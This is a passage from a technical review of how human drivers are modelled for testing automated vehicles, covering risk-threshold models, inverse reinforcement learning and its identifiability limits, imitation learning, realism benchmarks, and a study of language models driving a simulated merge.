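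In the third pair of participants, the fitted upper thresholds were 0.488 for the left driver and 0.631 for the right driver. Ignoring the small shifts, if both perceive a risk of 0.55, the left driver changes speed and the right driver does nothing. The left driver's lower threshold is 0.058, so the new plan has to cut the risk to less than 0.05. The real left driver also did most of the collision avoidance in this pair. The upper thresholds refer to the chance of a crash if the driver never changes the plan, so they are not as reckless as they look.

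### How closely the simulated pairs resemble the real ones

To fit the thresholds, Siebinga and colleagues simulated 625 pairs of upper and lower thresholds in each of the 11 conditions. For every human trial, they found the pair that best reproduced the driver's change of speed in the first second, then combined these pairs into one per driver. They ran the resulting 18 simulated drivers through all 990 trials.

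The simulated drivers collided 29 times, compared with 28 for the participants, and left an average gap of 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5. Their speed traces had the same triangular shapes as the participants'. When one person in a pair had done nearly all the work, the split was also uneven in simulation. A projected lead raised the simulated drivers' chance of going first by about as much as it raised the participants'.

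Relative speed had a weaker effect on who went first in the model than it did among the participants. The model also matched the participants' average gap better than their gaps in particular conditions, where it tended to make small gaps too large and large gaps too small. Although no participant stopped, a few simulated drivers accelerated, then switched to braking and came to a complete stop because the other car was already braking.

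The fitting used only the first second of each trial, so the gaps and the merging order are partly real predictions. But they concern the same 18 people, and the researchers had tuned some of the model's other settings by hand to match the data. They also compared the model only with the participants, so the results don't show whether a simulated driver with a weighted cost would have done as well if it could choose only constant accelerations.

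*Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework* (Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov, 2025) applies the idea to a more realistic highway, with a 300-metre merge lane and steering. The paper reports 900 simulations in nine conditions taken from an earlier simulator study. As in that study, the merging driver went first more often when the initial gap was larger and the speed difference was smaller, but how often the merging driver went first differed substantially between the two studies in three of the nine conditions. Siebinga and colleagues compare only the direction of these effects, because the human data came from one-off decisions rather than from two people reacting to each other.

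The threshold could be used to adjust the merging driver's style. Raising it by 0.01 increased that driver's odds of going first by about a quarter, but the main-road driver's threshold had no clear effect. The results were also very sensitive to errors in how drivers perceived each other's motion. Too little error made the same driver always go first in some conditions, and too much made the cars collide unrealistically often. A tester would therefore have to set the perception error carefully before using the threshold to adjust driving style.

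### Writing the threshold as a feature

A defender of IRL can reply that a threshold is just another feature. If $R$ is the perceived risk and $\rho$ the threshold, the modeller can add

$$f_{\text{risk}} = \max(0,\; R - \rho)$$

to the cost. The feature is zero while the risk is acceptable and grows once it isn't. With a large enough weight, the cheapest plan is the one that the risk limit would have produced, provided some plan satisfies the limit.

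The reply is stronger because the threshold model already minimises a cost. It weights speed and acceleration equally when choosing a plan, and the 2025 version has four weighted terms, for speed, heading, jerky steering and staying too long in the merge lane. The disagreement is therefore about how safety enters the decision. If closeness to other vehicles is an ordinary weighted feature, a driver in enough of a hurry will accept any amount of risk. With a risk threshold of 0.5, the driver refuses a plan with a risk of 0.6 however much time it would save, but accepts a risk of 0.4 to save a second. An experimenter could tell the two models apart by paying participants different amounts to arrive early, but the Delft experiment offered no such reward.

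The extra feature does not explain when drivers act. A driver who continuously minimised this cost would make constant small corrections to keep the risk at the limit. In the threshold model, the driver waits until the risk passes the upper threshold, cuts it far below the lower one, and then holds the pedal steady. A cost function could reproduce this behaviour by adding a fixed penalty for every change of acceleration, however small. The total would still be a weighted sum, but the penalty would jump from zero to its fixed value as soon as the acceleration changed. Levine and Koltun's local expansion could not handle that jump because it needs the slope of the cost. Wu and colleagues' sampling method might, because it only has to calculate the cost of trajectories that have already been generated.

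$\rho$ is also harder to learn because it sits inside the feature instead of multiplying it. The usual learning rule cannot adjust it, so a modeller would have to search over possible values, as Siebinga and colleagues did. Thresholds are no easier to recover than weights. Siebinga and colleagues point out that a trial shows only whether the risk exceeded the upper threshold, much as a single yielding driver showed only that the weight on closeness was above 1.8. The defenders are right that a cost function can contain a risk limit, but standard IRL would learn neither the limit nor the timing.

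### Learning to drive from recordings

The simplest way to learn from recordings is behaviour cloning, a kind of imitation learning. Rahmani and colleagues describe it as finding the network $\pi$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(s_i),\, a_i\big),$$

where $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the human driver did in it, and $\ell$ measures the difference between the network's action and the human's. If the driver braked at 1 m/s² and the network brakes at 0.6 m/s², a squared-error measure adds 0.16. No one has to assume that the driver was minimising anything.

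The network is trained only on situations that human drivers got into, so it performs badly once its accumulated errors take it into unfamiliar ones, a problem called covariate shift. In one remedy, DAgger, engineers run the network, ask experts what they would have done in the situations it reached, and retrain it on the answers, which is expensive. Recordings also contain few of the dangerous situations that testers care about most. Rahmani and colleagues warn that cloned drivers may match recorded driving and still respond implausibly when another vehicle does something new, as a vehicle under test is likely to do.

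Generative adversarial imitation learning trains the simulated driver inside the simulation. One network drives, while a second learns to distinguish its driving from the recordings. The first is trained to make its driving harder to distinguish. In work that Rahmani and colleagues review, drivers trained this way on NGSIM followed other cars and kept their lanes more realistically than cloned drivers, especially over longer periods. The method is closely related to IRL but does not recover a cost. Training can be unstable, particularly when many cars learn at once.

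Newer generative models produce trajectories for all the cars in a scene. Diffusion models do this by refining random noise step by step, which gives varied traffic but is slow. Other models divide motion into a vocabulary of short movements and predict the next one, as a language model predicts the next word. These can run in real time, but rounding each movement to the nearest entry in the vocabulary introduces small errors that accumulate.

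In self-play, simulated drivers learn by trial and error among other learning drivers, so they get plenty of practice at reacting to each other. Rahmani and colleagues caution that these drivers may settle on conventions that people don't follow. In the two-by-two merge, for example, they could settle on either driver going first, and nothing in the training indicates which convention people use. Some researchers therefore start with imitation and use trial and error only to refine the result.

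### Scoring realism

The best-known comparison of such models is a benchmark run by the self-driving company Waymo. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, each entry receives one second of recorded traffic and must produce 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. The score depends on how probable the recorded future is given those 32 versions, based on speeds, accelerations, distances, collisions and whether vehicles stay on the road. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, which lists results up to January 2026, ranks the model SMART-R1 first with a score of 0.786, and the top ten scores are within 0.004 of one another.

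A score of 0.786 is hard to judge. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* gives reference points calculated on scenes without recorded collisions or off-road driving. Copies of the real trajectories scored 0.820 and random driving 0.454. The leaderboard uses other scenes, so these scores are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the best models are close to the highest achievable score.

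Cornelisse, who co-wrote the survey with Rahmani, doubts that the score measures human-likeness well. Collisions and off-road events account for half of it. In 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories included a collision and 16.3% an off-road event, and most of these were probably labelling errors. A driver who never crashed or left the road but otherwise copied the recordings exactly would score only 0.72 and rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The score also ignores timing, so braking early and braking late can count the same.

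Waymo requires entrants to simulate the automated vehicle too, and scores it on how well it imitates the recording. This is another problem for merging tests, because the other cars never have to deal with a vehicle that deliberately drives differently. Cornelisse recommends measuring how drivers accept gaps, yield and negotiate, which would be more useful for testing a merge than raising the current score by another 0.004.

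### Language models at the same merge

Mohammad and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models could replace the participants in the Delft experiment without any training on driving data. They used OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. Two copies of the same model each controlled one car. Every simulated second, each copy received a text with the cars' positions and speeds, their recent behaviour and its own previous plan. It had to choose whether to merge first or yield, briefly explain its choice, and list its accelerations for the next four seconds. The simulator applied the first second of those accelerations, then sent each copy an updated text.

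Each model drove the same 11 combinations of speed and headway ten times. The table compares the models with the participants. The gap and speed figures leave out collisions.

| | Participants | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials ending in a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Typical deviation from initial speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
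| Both drivers clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

(The participants' average gap is smaller here than the 4.5 metres in the threshold study, although both analyses use the same experiment, so the gaps are comparable only within each study.)

o3 was far more cautious than people. Gemini looks human on three of the four measures, but it crashed in a quarter of its trials, and its average gap leaves those trials out. A tester who checked only the averages would have missed the most important difference.

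An extra metre of projected lead tripled o3's odds of going first, as it did for the human participants, and raised Gemini's by about 65%. Neither model responded to speed as people do. Being 0.8 m/s faster sharply lowered the participants' odds of going first, but it made no clear difference for o3 and multiplied Gemini's odds by about five. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that a text description may be a poor basis for weighing position and speed together.

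Both models also produced straight-line speed traces like the participants'. This is weaker evidence of human-like control than it seems, because the simulator let the models update their plans only once a second and gave each model its previous plan as input.

Mohammad and colleagues then removed parts of the instructions one at a time. Without the reminder of its previous plan, o3 became less likely, like people, to go first when it was faster, but its average gap grew to 10.63 metres. Gemini collided in 38.18% of trials without the record of recent behaviour, and in 14.55% without the instruction to drive like a human. The latter is only eight collisions in 55 trials, so the improvement could be chance. No change made either model match people on every measure, and changes that helped one model often did not help the other. Later models may behave differently, but a tester would have to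 check each combination of model and instructions separately.

### Style settings in learned drivers

IRL's defenders also argue that a tester can make an IRL driver more cautious by raising the weight on closeness, while a large learned network has no single parameter for caution.

A tester cannot make a basic behaviour cloning model drive more aggressively on request, but can do so with many newer learned models. Rahmani and colleagues describe a diffusion model, Diffusion Planner, that users can steer towards safety, comfort or speed without retraining it. Other models, such as CtRL-Sim, take an extra input that controls behaviour, and a version of adversarial imitation separates out factors that represent driving style.

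Rahmani and colleagues warn that such controls can push a model beyond anything in its training data, and that someone has to calibrate them. If recordings contain few aggressive merges, the model's behaviour at the most aggressive setting is partly a guess. A weight in a cost function still has a definite meaning at such extremes, because the modeller can calculate how a driver with that weight would trade closeness against time, even if no real driver has that weight.

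The advantage is smaller when the weights control a car. In HAD-Gen, the same learned weights produced clearly different collision rates for cautious and aggressive drivers only when all the cars learned together. Testers who use weights would still have to measure how the resulting cars drive, as they would with a learned model's style setting.

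## What must be assumed before driving reveals its weights

A weight in a cost function keeps its meaning even in situations nobody recorded, but that helps a tester only if the weight is really the driver's own. Recordings contain positions and speeds, not preferences, so a modeller has to make assumptions to get from one to the other. The methods described so far rely on six:

1. The driver minimises a cost, either exactly or with errors that become exponentially rarer as they become more costly.
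2. The list of features is complete.
3. The weights stay the same throughout the manoeuvre.
4. The modeller knows how far ahead the driver plans.
5. The modeller knows what speed the driver wants to reach.
6. The drivers whose demonstrations the modeller pools all have the same weights.

When one of these assumptions is false, the model sometimes fits the recordings badly, which is a useful sign of the problem, but it can also fit them well with the wrong weights.

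### Several costs that fit one driver

Even if the other assumptions hold, too many sets of weights fit a driver who minimises cost exactly. If every weight is zero, for example, every trajectory has the same cost, so zero weights fit a tailgater and a nervous beginner equally well. Assuming exponential errors rules out zero weights, because a driver with those weights would choose all trajectories equally often, and real drivers don't.

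But the errors bring an ambiguity of their own. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with similar methods in economics. In both fields, a common formula for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)} ,$$

where $Q$ is the action's long-run value (a cost with its sign reversed) and $\sigma$ is the noise level. Only the ratio $Q/\sigma$ affects the probabilities, so doubling every weight and the noise level changes nothing.

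Fixing $\sigma$ at 1, as Wu and colleagues do, becomes a problem when a modeller compares drivers who differ in consistency. The ramp driver who yields in seven out of ten merges and has a weight of 1 on time has a closeness weight of 2.65 if $\sigma$ is 1, but 3.5 if $\sigma$ is 2. A fairly careful driver and a more careful but more erratic one would therefore yield equally often at this merge. A different merge could separate them in principle. If going first scored 3 for closeness instead of 2, the first driver would yield 97% of the time and the second 93%, but detecting that difference would take many merges.

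Rawat and Rust also describe another interpretation of the noise, in which economists often attribute it to things the person can see and the observer can't. For example, a ramp driver who usually yields may go first on one occasion because the other driver waved. Under this interpretation, $\sigma$ measures the effect of what is missing from the recording, and a simulated driver with the same $\sigma$ would act at random where the real driver had a reason.

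Features that rise and fall together cause a similar problem. Suppose the cost includes lost time, $f_1$, and shortfall from the speed limit, $f_2$, and that $f_2$ is exactly twice $f_1$ in everything the driver could have done. Then

$$w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 = (w_1 + 2w_2)\, f_1 ,$$

and the data can determine only $w_1 + 2w_2$. If that total is 3, weights of 3 and 0 fit as well as weights of 1 and 1, or 0 and 1.5. The usual learning rule, started from zero, would settle on 0.6 and 1.2, because it moves the second weight twice as fast as the first. Different starting weights, or different units for the shortfall, would produce a different split. The choice makes no difference until the simulated driver reaches a road where the two features come apart, such as one with a lower speed limit. Real features are rarely correlated this perfectly, but the closer they come, the more data it takes to separate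 their weights.

### Missing features and changing weights

If a feature is missing from the list, the fitting procedure assigns its influence to listed features that resemble it. For example, leaving courtesy out of Sun and colleagues' lane-change model made the drivers seem hurried. A modeller can test whether adding a particular feature improves predictions, but only if someone has thought of that feature.

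Weights may also change during a merge, for instance if a driver becomes less patient as the ramp runs out. Suppose a driver who is 5 m/s below the desired speed accelerates at 1 m/s² when plenty of ramp is left, but at 2 m/s² near the end. Under the earlier acceleration example, the ratio of the speed weight to the comfort weight rises from 1/6 to 1. A maximum entropy model with fixed weights would treat this difference as random variation, so the simulated driver would be as likely to hurry at the start of the ramp as at the end, even though the real driver's acceleration was completely predictable from the amount of ramp left.

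### An unseen goal that looks like a driving style

The same example shows how much depends on knowing the driver's goal. Suppose a driver starts $D$ m/s below the desired speed and picks an acceleration $a$ to hold for $T$ seconds. The ratio of weights that makes $a$ the best choice is

$$k = \frac{a}{T\,(D - Ta)} .$$

The modeller observes only $a$ and has to get $D$ and $T$ from somewhere else. The earlier example assumed $D = 5$ and $T = 2$, which gave the cautious driver a ratio of 1/6. If that driver wants to go 10 m/s faster instead of 5, the same ratio produces an acceleration of 2 m/s², which required a ratio of 1 when $D$ was 5.

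Two hypothetical drivers, Ann and Ben, are both travelling at 20 m/s. Ann wants to reach 25 m/s and has a ratio of 1. Ben wants to reach 30 m/s and has a ratio of 1/6. Both accelerate at 2 m/s², so a modeller who assumes that everybody wants to drive at 25 m/s will give them the same weights and call them both aggressive. Venkatesh and colleagues, for example, risk this mistake by measuring speed loss as the shortfall from the speed limit, since many people want to drive faster or slower than that.

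Ann and Ben behave differently at other speeds, even if Ben's high desired speed also counts as aggressive. At 22.5 m/s, Ann accelerates at 1 m/s² and Ben at 1.5 m/s². At 25 m/s, Ann holds her speed while Ben still accelerates at 1 m/s². Observing the same driver at two speeds would reveal both the ratio and the desired speed, if neither changed in between. But a camera above a ramp usually records each driver only once, for a few seconds.

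An error in the planning time $T$ can distort the weights just as much. If the driver who accelerates at 2 m/s² plans to hold that acceleration for 2.4 seconds instead of 2, the ratio is 4.2 instead of 1. Over 2.4 seconds the driver gains 4.8 of the missing 5 m/s, which makes sense only for someone who cares about little except speed. At 2.5 seconds, no finite ratio fits. For the driver who accelerates at 1 m/s², changing $T$ from 2 to 2.4 seconds moves the ratio only from 0.167 to 0.160. In this example, the weights of the more aggressive driver, who matters more in a safety test, are much more sensitive to a wrong planning time.

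### Foresight that changes with the situation

People probably vary how far ahead they look. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built this variation into IRL and tested it on recordings of 47 people in a simulated highway task. Participants drove along a three-lane road and scored more points the faster they went. An episode ended when they crashed, ran out of fuel or overtook every other car.

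Kim and colleagues trained four simulated drivers that shared one reward but added it up over different periods, from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Each used a learned estimate of any later reward. Another network combined the four according to the situation. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the participant's action in traffic scenarios not used in training.

| Method | Correct actions |
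|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited foresight | 62.9% |
| One fixed period | 65.4% |
| Mix of periods fixed within each episode | 67.5% |
| Mix of periods varying with the situation | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 79.4% |

The last two IRL methods in the table use the same four simulated drivers, so the gain from 67.5% to 71.8% comes from letting the mix change during an episode. But behaviour cloning, which infers no preferences, predicted the next action better than any of the IRL methods.

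Varying the foresight also changed the inferred preferences very little. The new rewards had a correlation of 0.86 with those from standard IRL, about the same as the correlation between two training runs of a single method. This is reassuring for users of the standard method, although the two methods share most of their other assumptions and could be wrong in the same way.

The model's foresight tended to extend further when there was a car in front, but the size of this shift for individual participants was only weakly reproducible between training runs (values of 0.17 to 0.28). A tester could not yet use it to describe a particular driver. The task also involved overtaking, where nobody had to negotiate over a single merge point.

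### Calm and aggressive drivers under one cost

Pooling data from different drivers has the same effect as letting one driver's weights change. Differences in style look like random variation, and the fitted weights may not describe any of the drivers.

*Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, examines a more complicated setting. Koev trained three simulated experts to cross an intersection without traffic lights. The egoistic expert's reward depended only on its own progress, the altruistic one's only on its effect on other cars, and the prosocial one's on both. Koev then combined equal amounts of their driving and used IQ-Learn, a recent IRL method, to learn a single reward from the mixture.

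| Driver | Collided | Got across | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic expert | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Prosocial expert | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Altruistic expert | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Learned from the mixture | 18% | 24% | 58% |

The learned driver was stationary about half the time and got across less often than the three experts did on average (41%). In a simpler grid world, the driver learned from the mixture stopped before the intersection and never crossed. Koev blames the attempt to explain conflicting behaviour with one reward. The choice of experts probably contributed, since a third of the demonstrations came from a driver that never got across. The drivers were also artificial and had only three target speeds to choose from, so the percentages do not show how badly pooling recordings of real merges would distort the learned reward.

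To remedy this, Koev pulls the learned reward towards a social angle chosen in advance, much like the one Le and Malikopoulos use. The driver got across 55% of the time and collided 29% of the time with the egoistic setting, compared with 46% and 23% with the prosocial setting. The same mixture could therefore produce distinct styles, but only because the designer specified which one to look for. That suits a manufacturer deciding how its own car should behave, but not a tester who needs to know which styles real drivers have.

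An alternative is multi-intent IRL, which sorts the demonstrations into groups and learns a separate reward for each. A tester wants all of these rewards, so Koev's objection that the method doesn't tell a designer which one to use hardly matters for testing. The harder problem is deciding how many groups there are and whether they reflect different kinds of driver or just different traffic.

### Preferences and mistakes

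Exponential errors are also a strong assumption, because people can make the same mistake every time. In the first merge example, a driver with a closeness weight of 3 yielded, because yielding had a cost of 8.9 and going first had a cost of 10.1. Suppose this driver always misjudges the gap and gives going first a closeness score of 1.5 instead of 2. Going first then seems to have a cost of 8.6, so the driver goes first and the modeller concludes that the closeness weight is below 1.8. Recording more of these merges would make the modeller more confident in this wrong estimate.

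Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer makes no assumption about how people go wrong. They describe a person as a pair: a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour, biases included. An observer who sees the behaviour $\pi$ can accept any pair for which

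$$p(R) = \pi .$$

Any reward then fits, because the planner could be one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. A driver who always yields may dislike being close to other cars and choose sensibly. Or they may enjoy being close and reliably choose what they like least, or have no preferences and yield out of habit. These explanations predict the same driving in every situation, so no further observation can distinguish them.

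Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and "no preferences, plus a habit of doing exactly this" contains almost nothing else. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds very little length, so the driver who enjoys closeness and plans backwards is about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person is longer than these absurd ones, because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as reasonable planning, which can't be learned from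 behaviour alone.

The more absurd explanations of driving behaviour are easy to dismiss. Hardly anyone wants to crash, so a modeller can safely require the weight on closeness to be positive. But the modeller still can't tell from this whether a driver who leaves small gaps is comfortable with them or misjudges them. Only the comfortable driver is aggressive in the usual sense, and the two might react very differently once they realised how close the other car was.

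### When the driver model is almost right

Driver models are usually neither perfect nor arbitrary, so it matters how much a small error distorts the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out mathematically which errors are harmless, and found that none are for a model that assumes exact optimisation.

Models that allow for noisy choices do better. In one common version, an action's probability rises exponentially with its long-run value. With this model, the modeller can recover a reward with the right best behaviour as long as the real person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of mistakes. Ranking all behaviours correctly is much harder, because the model must then be right about everything except the noise level. A simulation needs this full ranking if its drivers sometimes take second-best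 actions. The same limit applies to the maximum causal entropy model, a version of the maximum entropy model in which people choose step by step.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that a very mild flaw in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. A longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives two examples that matter for driving. The model can be wrong about how actions change the situation, such as how a car responds to the pedals, or about the discount rate, which sets how much less the future counts than the present and so plays a similar role to the planning horizon. Skalse and Abate use a scale on which 0 means that the inferred reward ranks all behaviour correctly and 1 is the largest possible error. None of the standard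 models can guarantee an error below 0.5, however small either mistake is.

These are worst-case results that cover every possible reward. A cost with six features allows far fewer, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such restrictions might rule out the problematic cases. Their proofs also concern a single person with nobody else to respond to. The theorems therefore show that a nearly correct driver model does not guarantee nearly correct weights, but not that the weights in any particular driving study are badly wrong. Both outcomes occur in the acceleration example, where adding 0.4 seconds to the planning time barely changed one driver's ratio and quadrupled the other's.

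### Predicting a driver and knowing what they want

Whether these assumptions matter depends on how the weights will be used. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using IRL to imitate someone, which requires only a reward that reproduces the behaviour, and using it to learn the person's motives, which requires the correct reward. An automated vehicle that has to predict a driver's next two seconds on a familiar ramp needs only the first kind of reward. At 20 m/s, Ann's and Ben's cost functions both predict an acceleration of 2 m/s², so the planner could use either.

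We need the right cost function to call Ben aggressive, and also to predict what he will do on an unfamiliar road. Rawat and Rust give an economic example of the second problem. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past behaviour gives little indication of what people would do if the tax fell. Economists therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to calculate how owners would respond to tax rates that had never existed. Testing an automated vehicle is similar, because the vehicle may drive in ways that the people in the recordings never encountered.

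Skalse and Abate show that even with the correct driver model, IRL can't guarantee that a reward learned in one environment will produce the right behaviour in another. Transfer can still work in practice, as it did when Wu and colleagues applied weights learned at a roundabout to merges with a different layout. But their predictions used the recorded car's goal, which may have limited the errors that a wrong desired speed could cause.

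A modeller who can't determine which reward is right still has to choose one or combine several. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the existing approaches into three groups. Some methods pick any reward that fits the observed behaviour, though it may not be the right one. Others plan for the worst case among the rewards that fit, which can make them too conservative. The rest look for behaviour that does well on average across those rewards.

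Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average, but the set of fitting rewards has no outer limit, so they have to average over a bounded part of it. They show that the obvious choice, giving equal weight to every reward whose values lie between −1 and 1, makes some behaviours more likely than others before any data are considered. A tester who draws closeness weights evenly from 0 to 10 has the same problem, since most of the resulting drivers yield. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose a range that favours no behaviour in advance and derive a formula for the average reward within it. They tested the method in numerical simulations that did not involve driving.

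For a simulated human, though, averaging may be the wrong goal. Suppose a modeller can't tell whether a recorded driver is like Ann or like Ben, and averages their costs, each with a comfort weight of 1. At 22.5 m/s, the averaged driver accelerates at about 1.13 m/s², while Ann would choose 1 and Ben 1.5. That compromise is reasonable for a machine that has to choose one action without knowing whom it is imitating, but a tester can run the test once with Ann and once with Ben to see whether the vehicle copes with both.

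## Whether drivers built from recovered weights behave like people

A simulated driver can be useful in a test even if its weights are wrong, as long as it drives like a person. Researchers can check this by letting it control a car in a recorded scene and comparing its driving with the real driver's. The result can depend heavily on how they compare the two.

### How a small error can hide a crash

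Suppose a person merges one metre behind another car. One simulated driver ends up 1.5 metres too far forward and hits that car, while another ends up 6 metres too far back and merges safely. The driver that crashes has only a quarter of the other's position error. Averaging the error over the whole approach makes the crash even harder to detect. If the first driver matches the person exactly for nine seconds and drifts steadily forward only in the tenth, its average error is about 7.5 centimetres, roughly the size of the errors in Wu and colleagues' study.

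In their 2021 validation study, Siebinga and colleagues give a similar example of a simulated car drifting sideways into a vehicle in the next lane. They recommend checking a driver model in two stages. In the first stage, called tactical, simple rules sort every run into exactly one category by the manoeuvre the simulated driver made, such as changing lanes, following the car ahead or colliding. The second stage, called operational, is a check of how the driver carried out that manoeuvre, using measures that human-factors research has linked to it, such as the time gap in car-following.

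Runs that end in a crash don't need the operational stage, because how smoothly the driver handled the car hardly matters if it crashed. Separating the manoeuvres also prevents misleading averages, since a single average gap for drivers who changed lanes and drivers who stayed behind describes neither group. The language model that matched people's average gap at a merge but crashed in a quarter of its trials would have failed at the tactical stage.

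Siebinga and colleagues set no general threshold for acceptable error, because the tolerable error depends on the planner that uses the model. An automated vehicle may accelerate into danger if the model wrongly predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane, but may just be too cautious if the model only underestimates the gaps that people leave.

### Replaying 3,279 lane changes

Siebinga and colleagues applied this method to an IRL driver that Sadigh and colleagues had used in one of the first planners to predict how people respond to an automated vehicle. Its cost is a weighted sum of four features:

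$$f_{\text{speed}} = (v - v_d)^2, \qquad f_{\text{lane}} = e^{-c(y - y_{\text{lane}})^2}, \qquad f_{\text{edge}} = e^{-c(y - y_{\text{edge}})^2},$$

$$f_{\text{near}} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x - x_o)^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{(y - y_o)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_d$ the desired speed, $x$ and $y$ the car's position along and across the road, and $(x_o, y_o)$ the position of another vehicle. The second feature is largest in the middle of a lane, so a driver who likes to stay there has a negative weight on it. The third is largest at the edge of the road. The fourth is largest when two vehicles are in the same place, and it fades over a metre or two sideways but over 15 metres or more along the road. The recorded drivers' desired speeds are unknown, so Siebinga and colleagues used each car's highest recorded speed.

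The demonstrations were all 5,581 single lane changes to the left in 57 of highD's 60 recordings. Siebinga and colleagues left out the three recordings with a merging lane. They also left out lane changes to the right, because German drivers must move back to the right when that lane is free, and none of the four features represents this rule. They treated each lane change as coming from a different driver and fitted the weights with Levine and Koltun's local expansion. The fitting produced weights for 3,279 lane changes and failed for the other 2,302, or 41%.

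Each of the 3,279 simulated drivers then started from the recorded position in the scene that had supplied its weights. It drove for as long as the recording lasted, repeatedly choosing the actions with the lowest cost over the next 0.2 seconds. The surrounding cars followed their recordings, and the simulated driver had access to their future positions. Siebinga and colleagues describe this as a best case for the model.

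| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the person had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

None of the real drivers had collided or left the road. If failed fits are included, the method reproduced fewer than a quarter of the original 5,581 lane changes. The replay may have contributed to some of the collisions, since a recorded car could not brake for a simulated driver who had stayed in its lane. Simulated drivers who changed lanes and then hit something were counted as collisions, so the simulated drivers changed lanes in somewhat more than 40.2% of cases.

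At the operational stage, Siebinga and colleagues compared 1,076 successful simulated lane changes with the human originals. When crossing the lane marking, the simulated drivers were on average 0.85 seconds behind the car ahead, and the people 1.05 seconds. The inverse of the time to collision averaged 0.47 per second for the simulated drivers and 0.19 for the people, equivalent to times to collision of about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds. These differences are statistically clear but small, at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and a few near-misses can raise an average inverse considerably.

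Most of the simulated drivers who stayed in their lane kept closing in on the car ahead and then tailgated it, whereas a person's gap usually drifts back and forth around a preferred size. This comparison is less fair than the one for lane changes, because the human examples came from 55 other cars, while the simulated drivers were in scenes that a real driver had chosen to get out of, perhaps because that driver was catching up with a slower car.

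### Why so many fits failed

The local expansion uses the logarithm of $|H|$, the determinant of the cost's curvature, which is undefined when the determinant is negative. Siebinga and colleagues found that the determinant could become negative when the fitting procedure rewarded drivers for deviating from their desired speed. The procedure initially pushed the speed weight strongly in that direction in 97% of the failed cases and in none of the 100 successful cases they checked.

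They suggest that a desired speed based on the highest recorded speed may not suit real traffic. They also suggest that the fitting might have worked if they had required each weight to have a sensible sign. A simplified case supports the second suggestion. Suppose a driver makes a single choice of speed, $s$ below the desired speed, and the only feature is the squared shortfall, with a weight of $w$. Apart from a constant, the local expansion gives this choice a log-probability of

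$$-w s^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2w),$$

which is highest at $w = 1/(2s^2)$. For a driver who is 3 m/s below the desired speed, the best weight is about 0.056, which is small but positive. If the search starts at $w = 1$, though, the slope there is $-9 + 0.5 = -8.5$. A step of 0.2 times the slope takes the weight to −0.7, where the logarithm doesn't exist and the search fails.

In this simplified case, the search fails even though a sensible weight exists. Sensible weights may also exist for many of the 2,302 failures, although they might still have produced bad driving. The slope also grows with the square of the shortfall, so the drivers most likely to drop out are those who spent the most time well below their top speed. The remaining 3,279 are therefore probably not representative of people changing lanes.

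### From a safe lane change to a careless driver

Siebinga and colleagues also watched a random selection of the runs to find out why the simulated drivers behaved so differently from the people they were based on. They found that some lane changes make no sense under this cost function, whatever the weights. For example, a person may move into a slow, crowded left lane to get past a truck further ahead. The benefit comes long after the 0.2 seconds that the simulated driver considers, and until then the move only brings the car closer to others.

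The fitting procedure then draws the wrong lesson from such a lane change. Suppose that, within the planning period, moving left raises the closeness score from 2 to 3 and changes nothing else. If closeness has a weight of $w$, moving left costs $w$ more than staying, so the maximum entropy model gives it a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{w}} .$$

The probability of the person's choice is 27% if $w$ is 1 and 48% if $w$ is 0.1. The procedure sets the weights to maximize this probability, so it lowers $w$.

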